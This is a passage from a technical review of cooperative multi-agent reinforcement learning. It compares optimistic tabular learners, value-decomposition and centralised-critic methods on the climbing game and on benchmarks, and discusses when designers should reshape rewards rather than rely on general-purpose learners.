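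LMRL2 was in the top group for correct policies in 11 of the 12 games, meaning that no method did significantly better. In the other game, the climbing game with a noisy (b, b), SOoN was slightly but significantly ahead. SOoN had the second-best record, with eight games in the top group.

The last game in the table puts the noise in the transitions instead of the rewards. The best first move, (a, a), leads to a valuable state half the time. Joint actions of b and c lead there 30 or 40% of the time, and pairing a with another action never does. A learner that remembers only the best outcome of each action cannot distinguish a, b and c, since each has led to the valuable state at some point. Plain Q-learning did better than the optimistic methods here because it at least estimates how often each action works.

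LMRL2 was less dominant at finding complete policies. It was in the top group in eight games, but in Gradient 2 it found a complete policy in only 548 runs, against 5,147 for the variable-rate learner WoLF-PHC. It still found a correct policy in 9,997 runs of that game, so the team usually learned a good path but not what to do if it left that path.

Wei and Luke's results call for some caution because they designed both LMRL2 and half of the games, and every game had two agents. They also let all methods run for as long as the slowest one needed, and LMRL2 is slow. Some of their results differ from Matignon and colleagues'. With all payoffs noisy, for example, hysteretic learners succeeded in 26% of Wei and Luke's runs but in none of Matignon and colleagues'. The two studies used different settings and different payoffs in the bottom row of the game. They agree on the main pattern, which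 is that optimism solves the ordinary climbing game but pure optimism becomes unreliable when noise is added.

### What the theorems guarantee

Distributed Q-learning has the simplest guarantee. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) notes that its tabular form finds an optimal joint policy in any cooperative game with deterministic rewards and transitions. The guarantee covers games with several states, heavy penalties and ties, but not games with random rewards or transitions.

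Agents that see each other's actions can do better. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, describe optimal adaptive learning, an algorithm that Wang and Sandholm published in 2002. It converges to a team-optimal policy even when transitions are random. The agents first learn the values of joint actions, then treat the best ones as worth 1 and all others as worth 0, so penalties no longer affect the choice. To break ties, they choose best replies to a sample of recent play until they all follow the same optimum. The drawback is that the agents need a table of joint-action values and must observe every action.

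Marden, Young and Pao proved that in games with one state, agents that see only their own rewards can learn to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Each agent has a "mood", either content or discontent with its recent payoff. Content agents mostly repeat their actions, while discontent ones try others. As deliberate experimentation becomes rarer, the team spends almost all its time on the joint actions with the highest total payoff, which in the climbing game means (a, a).

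Yongacoglu and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for independent learners in games with several states and random transitions. Their agents keep their policies almost fixed for a long phase, so each agent's partners barely change their behavior and ordinary Q-learning gives reliable values. At the end of the phase, each agent scores its policy. If the score is clearly below its best recent score, the agent is much more likely to replace the policy with a random one.

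With suitable settings, the probability that the team is using an optimal policy eventually stays as close to 1 as the designer likes. This result requires that every agent sees the full state, that all agents change policies at the same times, and that the team can get from any state to any other. Some tolerances must also be below limits that depend on the game, so a designer who does not know the game cannot calculate those limits.

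The guarantee does not cover how quickly agents learn an optimal policy. The proof relies on the chance that all agents jump to an optimal policy in the same phase. If each dissatisfied agent in the climbing game picks a random action with probability 0.5, the chance that two of them both pick action a is at least (0.5 × ⅓)², or 1 in 36. With ten agents and three actions each, that lower bound falls to 1 in about 60 million, and every attempt takes a whole phase of learning. A real team may find the optimum sooner in other ways, but the theorem does not rely on them.

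Hysteretic, lenient and FMQ learners have no comparable proofs. According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, the case for them is entirely experimental.

### How much a learner has to know about the rewards

Fulda and Ventura wanted learners that work "regardless of the reward structure". Distributed Q-learning comes closest to this goal. In a deterministic game, it works with a constant amount of exploration as long as its starting value is no higher than the lowest possible reward.

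When there is noise, the right settings depend on the rewards. Wei and Luke set LMRL2's θ to 10 million for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 for the version with a noisy (b, b) and 10 for the version with all payoffs noisy. With these settings, an agent starts to accept half of bad rewards after it has used an action about 3,900, 2,100 and 1,200 times, respectively. An agent has to stop ignoring bad rewards sooner in a noisier game, but if it does not know the payoffs, it cannot easily tell how noisy they are.

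The other learners have similar limits. If the penalty in the climbing game were −50 instead of −30, a hysteretic agent 2 with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 would value a at 5.0 and c at 5.42 when its partner acts randomly, so it would choose c. Recursive FMQ is sensitive to the size of the noise. If (b, b) gave a reward of 16 or −2, its average would still be 7, but the combined value of b would approach 11.5, so b would look better than a.

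Even the scale of the rewards can matter. LMRL2's softmax rule hardly distinguishes between actions when all values are close to zero, so Wei and Luke had to adjust a second setting for a game with rewards between 0 and 1. They tried using the rank of each action instead of its value, which would make the scale irrelevant. This helped in some games, but in Relative Overgeneralization 3 the number of successful runs dropped from 7,332 to 1,739.

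There is also evidence that the same settings can work for a fair range of rewards. With the same settings in four games, Panait and colleagues' original lenient learner found a best joint action in 99.2% of runs of the ordinary climbing game, 99.9% with a noisy (b, b), 93.5% with all payoffs noisy, and every run of the penalty game with k = −10. FMQ did so in only about 40% of runs with all payoffs noisy, despite extensive tuning. But Panait and colleagues chose their settings after preliminary tests on these same games, so the results do not show how well the settings would work in a new game.

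The learners also depend on their partners using the same method. When Wei and Luke paired one LMRL2 agent with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, the pair found (a, a) in 27 of 10,000 runs. With a hysteretic partner, the agent succeeded in seven. With a distributed Q-learner, it succeeded in 9,933 runs of the ordinary game but in only two when all payoffs were noisy. Wei and Luke did not retune the partners for these tests, so better results may be possible.

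For these table-based learners, "regardless of the reward structure" is accurate only for deterministic games in which the designer controls the whole team. With noisy rewards, the designer needs to know roughly how large the noise and the penalties are, which is still much less than they would need to know to make the best action dominant.

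## Have deep-learning methods produced more general learners?

A learner that keeps a table needs a separate entry for every situation, which rules out tasks with camera images or very many possible positions. Deep-learning methods replace the table with a neural network that estimates values or action probabilities, and the network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Most of these methods also use extra information during training. In a simulator, the training program has access to the full state and every agent's action, but after training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

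The approach is algorithm-oriented because it leaves the rewards unchanged. It also seems to answer an old objection to joint-action learning, that agents often can't see their partners' actions. During training, the program can observe that (a, a) gives a reward of 11 in the climbing game. It then has to turn this information into a separate rule for each agent, and that step causes most of the difficulty.

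### Value decomposition

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues proposed value-decomposition networks (VDN). Each agent has a network that gives a value Qᵢ to each of its actions, based on what the agent has observed so far. The team's value is the sum:

Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

Training adjusts all the networks together until the sum of their outputs, Q_tot, predicts the team's return. After training, each agent picks the action to which its own network gives the highest value. Because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, these separate choices form the joint action with the highest Q_tot.

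QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the sum with a second network that mixes the agents' values and can take the full state into account. The mixing must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX guarantees this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network. Both methods therefore satisfy what researchers call the Individual-Global-Max condition, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states as

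argmax Q_tot(s, **a**) = (argmax Q₁(s, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, aₙ)),

where argmax stands for the action, or joint action, with the highest value.

The condition itself excludes very little. In the climbing game, each agent could assign 1 to action a and 0 to its other actions, and their highest-valued actions would form the best joint action. But the condition only ties the agents' choices to Q_tot, which is an estimate. If a sum or a monotonic mix cannot match the real payoffs, the agents will agree on the wrong joint action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a game with two actions per agent that meets the condition, but VDN's estimate stays off by 8 in every cell however much data it gets.

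### The climbing game as a sum

Suppose two VDN agents play the climbing game at random, so that all nine joint actions occur equally often. To fit the payoffs with the smallest squared error, the sum of the agents' values for each cell must equal the average of its row plus the average of its column, minus the average of the whole table (−3.44).

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
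|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | −9.22 | −10.56 | 0.78 |
| **b** | −8.56 | −9.89 | 1.44 |
| **c** | −1.22 | −2.56 | 8.78 |

The fit estimates the payoff at 8.78 for (c, c) and −9.22 for (a, a), although the actual payoffs are 5 and 11. The program has received the payoff of 11 many times, but a sum cannot represent a payoff that depends on both agents choosing a together.

This is action shadowing again. Whenever two agents explore independently, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against the partner's current behaviour, just as an ordinary independent Q-learner does. VDN agents should therefore drift to (c, c) and then to (b, b), for the reasons Claus and Boutilier described in 1998.

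A monotonic mix fits better but leads to the same choice. It requires a single ranking of agent 1's actions that holds whatever agent 2 does. The climbing game has no such ranking, because a beats b when agent 2 plays a but loses to b when agent 2 plays b. Under random play, the closest monotonic table gives (c, c) a value of exactly 5 and (a, a) only 4.25.

### Designs without the restriction

Several later methods loosen the link between the agents' values and the team's. WQMIX keeps the monotonic mix but gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the current choice, so the −30s distort the fit less. QTRAN trains a separate, unrestricted network for joint actions and adds penalties that push the agents' choices towards the joint action with the highest value in that network. QPLEX can represent every set of values that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition. ResQ adds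 a correction that is never positive, which can lower the value of bad joint actions without changing the value of the best one.

Training may not find the best joint action even when a method can represent it. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which joint actions each method can get stuck on. They call a joint action stable if a team that currently prefers it still prefers it after the networks have fitted the payoffs as well as they can. With WQMIX, the best joint action is not stable in some games, whatever weight the designer chooses. With QPLEX, the best joint action is stable, but so are some worse ones, and where the team ends up depends on where it starts. With ResQ, only the best joint action is stable, but several fits are equally good, and some of them lead the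 team away from it.

Tao and colleagues therefore let the team choose in several rounds. The first round is ordinary QMIX. In each later round, the method subtracts the value of the previous choice from every joint action's value and replaces negative results with zero. If the first round of the climbing game ended at (c, c), which pays 5, the second round would use this table:

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
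|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalties gone, a, b and c now average 2, 1 and 0 for agent 1 against a random partner, and 2, 0.67 and 0.33 for agent 2, so both choose a. In the next round nothing improves on the payoff of 11, and the agents keep (a, a). The method changes the payoffs much as a task-oriented designer would, but it does so inside the learner and without knowing the best joint action in advance.

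The drawback is that execution is no longer fully decentralised. In every round the agents need to know the whole team's previous choice, and some component has to query a joint-action network to decide when to stop.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games in which very few joint actions earn a positive reward and a single deviation brings a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, it always found the best joint action, while QMIX earned close to the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions earn a positive reward. The method often failed in these games but still did better than the others.

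They also used a chase in which it takes at least two of the eight predators to catch a prey, and predators lose points for trying alone. When the penalty was zero, every method did well. As it rose to 5 points, the older methods learned to stop trying to catch anything and ended with a return of about zero. The new method did best at every penalty level. The older methods were the same in every test, so their apparent skill at teamwork depended on the size of the penalty.

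A simpler idea is to drop the monotonic restriction and hope that training still finds a good solution. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this with QMIX in *Beyond Monotonicity* and tested it on two one-step games with three actions per agent. In the first, the best joint action gives a reward of 12, four others give 0 and the rest give −12. Ordinary QMIX valued the best joint action at −12 and chose one worth 0. The unrestricted version learned all the rewards and chose the best action. In the second game, QMIX chose a joint action worth 10, while the unrestricted version again chose one worth 12.

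This worked because the agents mostly chose the actions they currently preferred. Hu and colleagues note that both versions fail if the agents act completely at random. They also offer a proof that, under nearly greedy play, learning moves away from any point where the network fits every payoff but the agents' own choices miss the best joint action. The proof is flawed because the error it analyses is a weighted sum of squares, which can't fall below zero and is already zero at such a point. The point is therefore a minimum, and gradient descent would not move away from it.

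The experiments are better evidence, but they include only two small games of this kind. In StarCraft and football tasks, the unrestricted version beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. But it also had a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different learning target, so the lack of a restriction may not explain the whole gain.

### Centralised critics

Actor-critic methods avoid the problem of splitting a team value into parts. Each agent has a policy network, the actor, that gives the probability of each action. A second network, the critic, estimates how good the results will be, and training shifts the policy towards actions that do better than this estimate. The agents need only their actors after training, so the critic can use information about the whole team.

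COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses the critic to work out each agent's contribution. Agent i learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′)),

where πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would have picked a′, and **a**₋ᵢ stands for the actions its partners actually took. The subtracted term is the average result over agent i's own options, as in Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, but COMA makes the comparison inside the learner. The task still pays one shared reward, and a trained critic replaces the extra simulations that a difference reward would require.

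As with difference rewards, the comparison reduces noise but does not remove the shadowing. Suppose both agents in the climbing game choose at random and the critic has learned all nine payoffs. When agent 1 plays a, its learning signal is 17.33 if agent 2 also plays a, −22.33 if agent 2 plays b and −3.67 if agent 2 plays c, for an average of −2.89. The averages for b and c are −2.22 and 5.11, so agent 1 moves towards c even though its critic has learned that the payoff is 11 when both agents play a.

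Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a policy can move in one update. Independent PPO gives each agent its own critic, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic. Neither method removes the averaging. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives a proof for a small task with two agents. Each agent can stay put for a safe reward of 1 or move on and wait for the other. Waiting gives no reward until both have arrived and can reach a larger reward. If each agent moves on with a small probability p, the expected loss from waiting alone is proportional to p, but the expected gain from meeting is proportional to p². At p = 1%, these factors are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Agents that start with such a small p and follow their own gradients learn never to move on.

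The results differ when several joint actions are equally good. In 2022, Fu and colleagues studied a game in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Neither a sum nor a monotonic mix of the agents' individual values can represent these payoffs, and the sum's best fit under random play values all four joint actions at 0.5. Policy-gradient agents with separate policies can solve the game easily, because once one agent chooses an action more often, its partner earns more by choosing the other. Fu and colleagues proved that such agents reach an optimum in this kind of game.

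In Fulda and Ventura's terms, policy gradients help with equilibrium selection but not with action shadowing. The stag hunt shows that action shadowing remains a problem. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), which uses regret to steer the agents, consistently reached stag-stag in the paper's experiments, while competing methods tended to settle for the safer option.

### Results across many tasks

Researchers noticed early that remedies for the small games did not carry over well. In 2019, Palmer and colleagues built a longer version of the climbing game with many possible observations and noisy rewards. Neural-network versions of the hysteretic and lenient learners did not consistently find near-optimal behaviour in it. Palmer and colleagues did better by having each agent discard episodes whose total reward fell outside a slowly widening range, so that it did not learn from early failures of coordination.

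A year later, Papoudakis and colleagues published a benchmark of nine deep-learning methods, including VDN, QMIX, COMA and both forms of PPO. One of its tasks was a repeated version of the climbing game. Most of the methods averaged about 7 per round, the reward for (b, b).

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and harder comparison of 11 methods on tasks without opponents. In the foraging tasks, several agents must stand next to a piece of food and pick it up at the same time, and the maximum score is 1. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf. In Pressure Plate, agents must stand on plates to open doors for one another. The table shows average scores for two value-decomposition methods and two methods with centralised critics.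 MAA2C is a simpler relative of multi-agent PPO.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents, 12 × 12 grid | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 5 agents, 20 × 20 grid | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30 × 30 grid | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents, tiny map | 0.00 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| Cooperative Pong | 199.57 | 197.78 | −0.33 | 13.22 |
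| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0.00 | 86.67 | 286.80 | 280.00 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300.00 | 0.00 | 487.80 | 0.30 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |

No method did well on every task. Value decomposition did best in the smallest foraging task and in Pong, but it fell far behind as the number of agents grew. Multi-agent PPO scored 280 in one kitchen and close to zero in another. In a third kitchen, Coordination Ring, none of the 11 methods averaged more than 0.13.

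Methods with special exploration techniques, which had set records on StarCraft and football, mostly did worse than the standard ones. One of them, EMC, needed 19 days to train in the warehouse, compared with nine hours for MAA2C. Papadopoulos and colleagues used five runs per task and mostly default settings, so careful tuning might close some of the gaps. But a general-purpose learner is much less appealing if it has to be retuned for each task.

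Their results also count against the 2020 benchmark's conclusion that value decomposition needs frequent rewards. QMIX scored 0.94 in a foraging task with three agents and rare rewards, but it scored 0 on a grid only one cell wider and longer.

More recent comparisons are just as uneven. In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on five tasks. Independent Q-learning, which has no mechanism for coordination, beat QMIX on three of them. The more flexible decompositions, QTRAN and QPLEX, were no more reliable than the simple ones. QTRAN scored 79.8 against QMIX's 10.5 in a task where agents hide their target from an opponent, but came last in one where each agent must occupy a different zone. QPLEX came last in a task that requires two agents to signal each other's goals.

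Gupta and colleagues' own method was first or close to first on all five tasks. Its agents combine information from their teammates' observations before acting, which QMIX agents and independent learners cannot do. DGN, an older method that also passes information between agents, did as well or nearly as well on four of the five.

Centralised training isn't always an advantage, even without neural networks. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) compared independent and centralised learners in a predator-prey chase on an 8 × 8 grid, where all agents saw the full state. When predators and prey moved at the same speed, the predators caught the prey fastest if both sides learned independently. But the centralised learners averaged over their joint table, which allows shadowing to return, so the result is better evidence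 about this way of using a joint table than about centralised training in general. The prey were also learning to escape, so capture times depended on both sides' learning.

### What the benchmarks reward

These methods owe much of their reputation to results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. About 72% of recent papers in the field use it, according to reviews cited in *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A high score would be good evidence of generality if the battles contained the coordination problems that learners fail to solve elsewhere.

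Tao and colleagues point out that one agent's choice in a single step has little effect on a battle in the benchmark, so the payoffs are close to monotonic and suit QMIX well. In Fulda and Ventura's terms, the benchmark is close to a constrained environment. QMIX's good scores there are consistent with its failure in the predator task, where a lone attack brings an immediate penalty.

The battles can also be easier than they look. In 2023, Ellis and colleagues found that teams could win on many of the maps with a fixed sequence of moves that ignored what the agents observed, because the battles varied so little. The researchers responded with a new version in which the starting positions and units change.

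Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked 37 scenarios from several benchmarks for a related weakness. Most of these tasks hide part of the state, so an agent should benefit from remembering what it saw earlier. They trained PPO agents with and without memory and found a reliable benefit in only 16 scenarios. Memory helped on all 12 StarCraft-like maps, but in none of the 16 Overcooked kitchens, 11 of which hide information from the agents. (The StarCraft result doesn't contradict Ellis and colleagues, since an agent that follows a fixed sequence also needs some way to keep track of time.)

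Memory didn't help in the card game Hanabi either, although players cannot see their own cards and have to rely on hints. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the learners, which failed to use their memory. So when memory doesn't help, the task may be too easy or the method too weak.

The opponent is usually fixed too. Jin and colleagues note that StarCraft experiments almost always use difficulty level 7, and argue that agents adapt to that opponent. They made the opponent stronger or weaker during training depending on how often the team won, and added a COMA-like method for dividing credit among agents. On a map where five marines fight six, these changes raised QMIX's win rate from 45–60% to 75–90%. Because they changed both the task and the learner, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to either change.

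Papers sometimes attribute a method's success to its fit with the benchmark. The method in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) beat its competitors on foraging tasks, which the paper explains by how well the method suits tasks that need precise coordination. This supports using the method for foraging but gives little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

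In *Laser Learning Environment*, Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which four agents of different colours cross a grid to reach exits. A laser beam kills any agent of another colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it while the others pass. The team earns 1 point for each of four gems, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit and 1 more when all four have done so. It loses 1 for each death, which also ends the episode. Most benchmarks reward necessary intermediate steps, but here the team earns nothing for blocking a laser, although nobody can finish without it.

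The best possible score is 9, and a good team needs about 30 steps. Molinghen and colleagues trained independent Q-learners, VDN and QMIX for a million steps, with 20 runs each. VDN did best, but its best policy scored only 6. Under that policy, the team collected all four gems and the red and yellow agents exited, but green and blue stayed trapped behind a laser. The missing 3 points were for getting those two out and completing the level.

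The agents did learn some teamwork. Red held the beam while yellow crossed, and the learned values were clearly lower for letting go too early. But they never found the longer sequence in which red and yellow wait for the others before collecting any further reward. Common improvements didn't help. Replaying surprising experiences more often and crediting rewards to several earlier steps at once both made the results worse. Molinghen and colleagues suspect that these two techniques focused learning on deaths, which were often the only feedback an exploring agent received near a laser. A bonus for unfamiliar states left the average about the same, although three of the four agents very occasionally got out.

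Molinghen and colleagues attributed the poor results to the lack of a reward for crossing lasers, but *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) points out that they had no direct evidence for this. Their training run of a million steps was also short compared with the 10 to 100 million that Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed for most of their tasks. Molinghen and colleagues considered adding intermediate rewards, which would probably have made the task easier, but decided against it because such rewards can lead agents to behave in unintended ways.

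## Why are general-purpose learners usually preferred?

Molinghen and colleagues did not change the rewards of their laser task, although none of their learners solved it. Many researchers would make the same choice. One reason, given by Fulda and Ventura, is that a general-purpose learner works whatever the rewards are. A designer can also reuse one good learner in many tasks. The reward defines the goal, and the designer may not be free to change it. Changing the reward well takes knowledge that the agents were supposed to gain by learning, and a changed reward can teach the wrong behaviour.

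### The reward defines the goal

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use the reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. On this view, a designer who raises the payoff for (a, b) in the climbing game gives the agents a different task rather than helping them with the original one.

In engineered systems, however, the designer often chooses the reward. A city's engineers decide what reward each traffic light's controller receives every second, even though the city will not give up its aim of shorter delays to suit a learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Fifteen had added rewards to guide learning, and 22 had refined their reward by trial and error. Even Sutton and Barto add an exploration bonus to the reward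 in one of their examples.

Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards: one that states the task and is used to judge the result, and one that the agent learns from, which the designer can adjust like a learning rate. *GARDEN* and Urgun and Gungor already do this. They rewrite the training reward but score every team by the original one. The argument from the goal is therefore a reason to keep the measure of success fixed, but it doesn't rule out changing the training reward. It also depends on having such a measure, which Booth and colleagues note is hard to write down for many tasks.

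### Knowing what to reward

To make action a dominant in the climbing game, the designer had to know that (a, a) was the best joint action. If designers always needed to know the solution in advance, changing the rewards would not help with tasks where the solution has to be learned.

Some designs, such as difference rewards and shared rewards, need only the team's objective, but neither solves the climbing game.

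A designer who lacks knowledge of the task can also search for a good reward, as Tang and colleagues did with random rewards. Language models can guess better than a random draw, but they still need many attempts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that writes and ranks rewards from a text description alone. Its average candidate failed, so finding a good one took several runs.

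More evidence helps the search. *GARDEN*'s language model could read the source code and write its own analyses of the training runs. Its reward led to an average win rate of 89.9% across the two new combat scenarios, compared with 84.2% and 79.2% for two simpler searches with the same number of candidates and trial runs. One of the simpler searches produced a reward that did worse than the default in battles with random units. However, *GARDEN*'s search used 155 calls to the language model instead of 18, and each method had only one search.

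The argument from knowledge is therefore strong when a person sets payoffs by hand, but much weaker when a search can test candidate payoffs on the original task, although this requires extra training runs.

### Changed rewards can teach the wrong thing

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. All had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to train a single agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, and the designers of the ten best agents would receive a bonus.

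The agent must spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain task reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added something to guide the agent.

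Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and tested whether it was as good at preventing hunger as the best policy under the plain reward. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the agent's reward at 1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it had only one of the two problems and −0.05 when it had both. If the food is nine steps from the water, the agent's best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and go hungry. It earns 0.5 on every step by continuing to drink, and it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty again. Most participants, like this one, ranked the four situations from best to worst. Only 30%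 mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time and may prefer many small ones.

The other main result was that many participants submitted overfitted rewards, which suit one algorithm or group of settings but work badly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a submission as overfitted if, with at least one of these algorithms, an earlier attempt by the same person beat it by about four or more steps without hunger per episode. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 such steps per episode with one of the algorithms and submitted one that gave 0.2.

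The 68% figure is a little high, because each earlier attempt had three chances to beat the final one, but a larger experiment without participants supports the conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learner did with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also compared 107 of the participants' rewards across four algorithms. The highest correlation, between PPO and a related method called A2C, was only 0.25. The plain task reward was the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C.

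The study covered only single agents on one small task, so it does not measure how often designers of team rewards make mistakes. Those designers can make more kinds of mistakes, because they also decide which agent receives the reward. Team bonuses can also favour the wrong recipe, as in Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, where nearly all the wrong soups contained one onion instead of the required three.

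But agents may learn nothing if designers leave the reward alone. Without bonuses, the chefs scored zero even in an easier kitchen, where each had a full set of ingredients and a serving counter. Hand-written bonuses shared between the chefs raised the average score there to 194.8, and the best reward from a language model raised it to 380.4. Designers can also limit the danger. Potential-based shaping would have stopped the simulated cyclist from riding in circles, and testing agents on the original reward immediately shows when a soup is useless.

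Overfitting is a problem for algorithm-oriented research too. If someone tuned a benchmark's rewards until one learner did well, a new learner may do worse only because those rewards do not suit it. Booth and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable.

### One learner for many tasks

The best evidence that a learner can be reused across tasks comes from single-agent learning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. With the same settings throughout, it beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. No cooperative learner has a comparable record, and none did well on every task in the comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

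Most learners are less general than they look. Distributed Q-learning assumes that rewards have no noise, and QMIX assumes that each agent can rank its actions without regard to its partners. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even two common single-agent methods, one for Atari games and one for simulated robots, share few settings. The learning rate for the robots is 16 times as high as the one for Atari. *MARL-GPT* (2026) offers one model for StarCraft, football and robot navigation, but that model learned by imitating experts that its developers had trained using an algorithm suited to each domain.

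Tuning can therefore amount to task-specific work. *Coordination Matters* (2026), a benchmark for cooperative learners, tries four combinations of settings for each algorithm at each problem size (small, medium and large). *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in half of the 18 tasks it examined.

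One reply is that good default settings may carry over to new tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained agents from recorded data with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. No algorithm was best on every dataset, and careful tuning often changed their ranking. But the runs also yielded strong defaults that transferred between datasets and that later users can start from. These experiments, too, used single agents.

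Tuning the learner is also safer than tuning the reward. A bad learning rate can ruin the result, but it cannot make a wrong soup more valuable than a right one. (The discount factor is an exception, because it affects which policy is best.)

Designers can reuse reward specifications as well as learners. *GARDEN* reused its reward programs, though only within a family of similar tasks, a much narrower range than DreamerV3's. *The End of Reward Engineering* goes further and argues that an instruction to avoid collisions and maximise throughput would suit two robots or twenty. It concedes that there was little direct evidence for teams, and that different models may turn the same vague instruction into quite different rewards.

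### Shaping the environment instead

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use the argument for general-purpose learners to support working on the task. They argue that robotics already has a general-purpose learner, PPO, which often works with its default settings. The time goes into "environment shaping", the manual work of preparing each task so that PPO can learn it. This includes choosing the rewards, what the agent observes, what its actions control, where it starts, which goals it practises and when a failed attempt ends.

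To show how much this work matters, they took three simulated robots from a popular benchmark and removed one kind of preparation at a time. They then scored each trained policy in an environment with no preparation. Higher scores are better.

| What they undid during training | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Detailed rewards | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
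| Designed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Selected observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early end to failed attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting positions | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

For the humanoid, the rewards mattered much less than the actions and observations, so a designer who changes only the rewards may miss the main obstacle. Practising more than one goal can also hurt. The robot hand did far better when it practised a single goal, probably because the test also used a single goal.

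The different kinds of preparation also interact. Park and colleagues tested Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes and revises rewards, on the four-legged robot. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the rewards and 0.967 when it designed only the observations, close to the human design's 0.973. When it designed both, the score fell to 0.196.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a learner works whatever the task looks like. PPO seems general partly because people have adapted so many tasks to it. The same doubt applies to other learners that do well on benchmarks, at least in robotics, where the published tasks have usually already been adapted in this way.

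Still, the position is less opposed to general-purpose learners than it appears. Park and colleagues judge every policy in the unprepared environment, so they don't change the goal. They want to automate the preparation, and they accept that better learning algorithms might also solve unprepared tasks. If a program prepared each task and PPO then learned it, the two together would effectively be a general-purpose learner. Their evidence also comes from single robots, and good observations would not stop two PPO agents in the climbing game from averaging over each other's actions.

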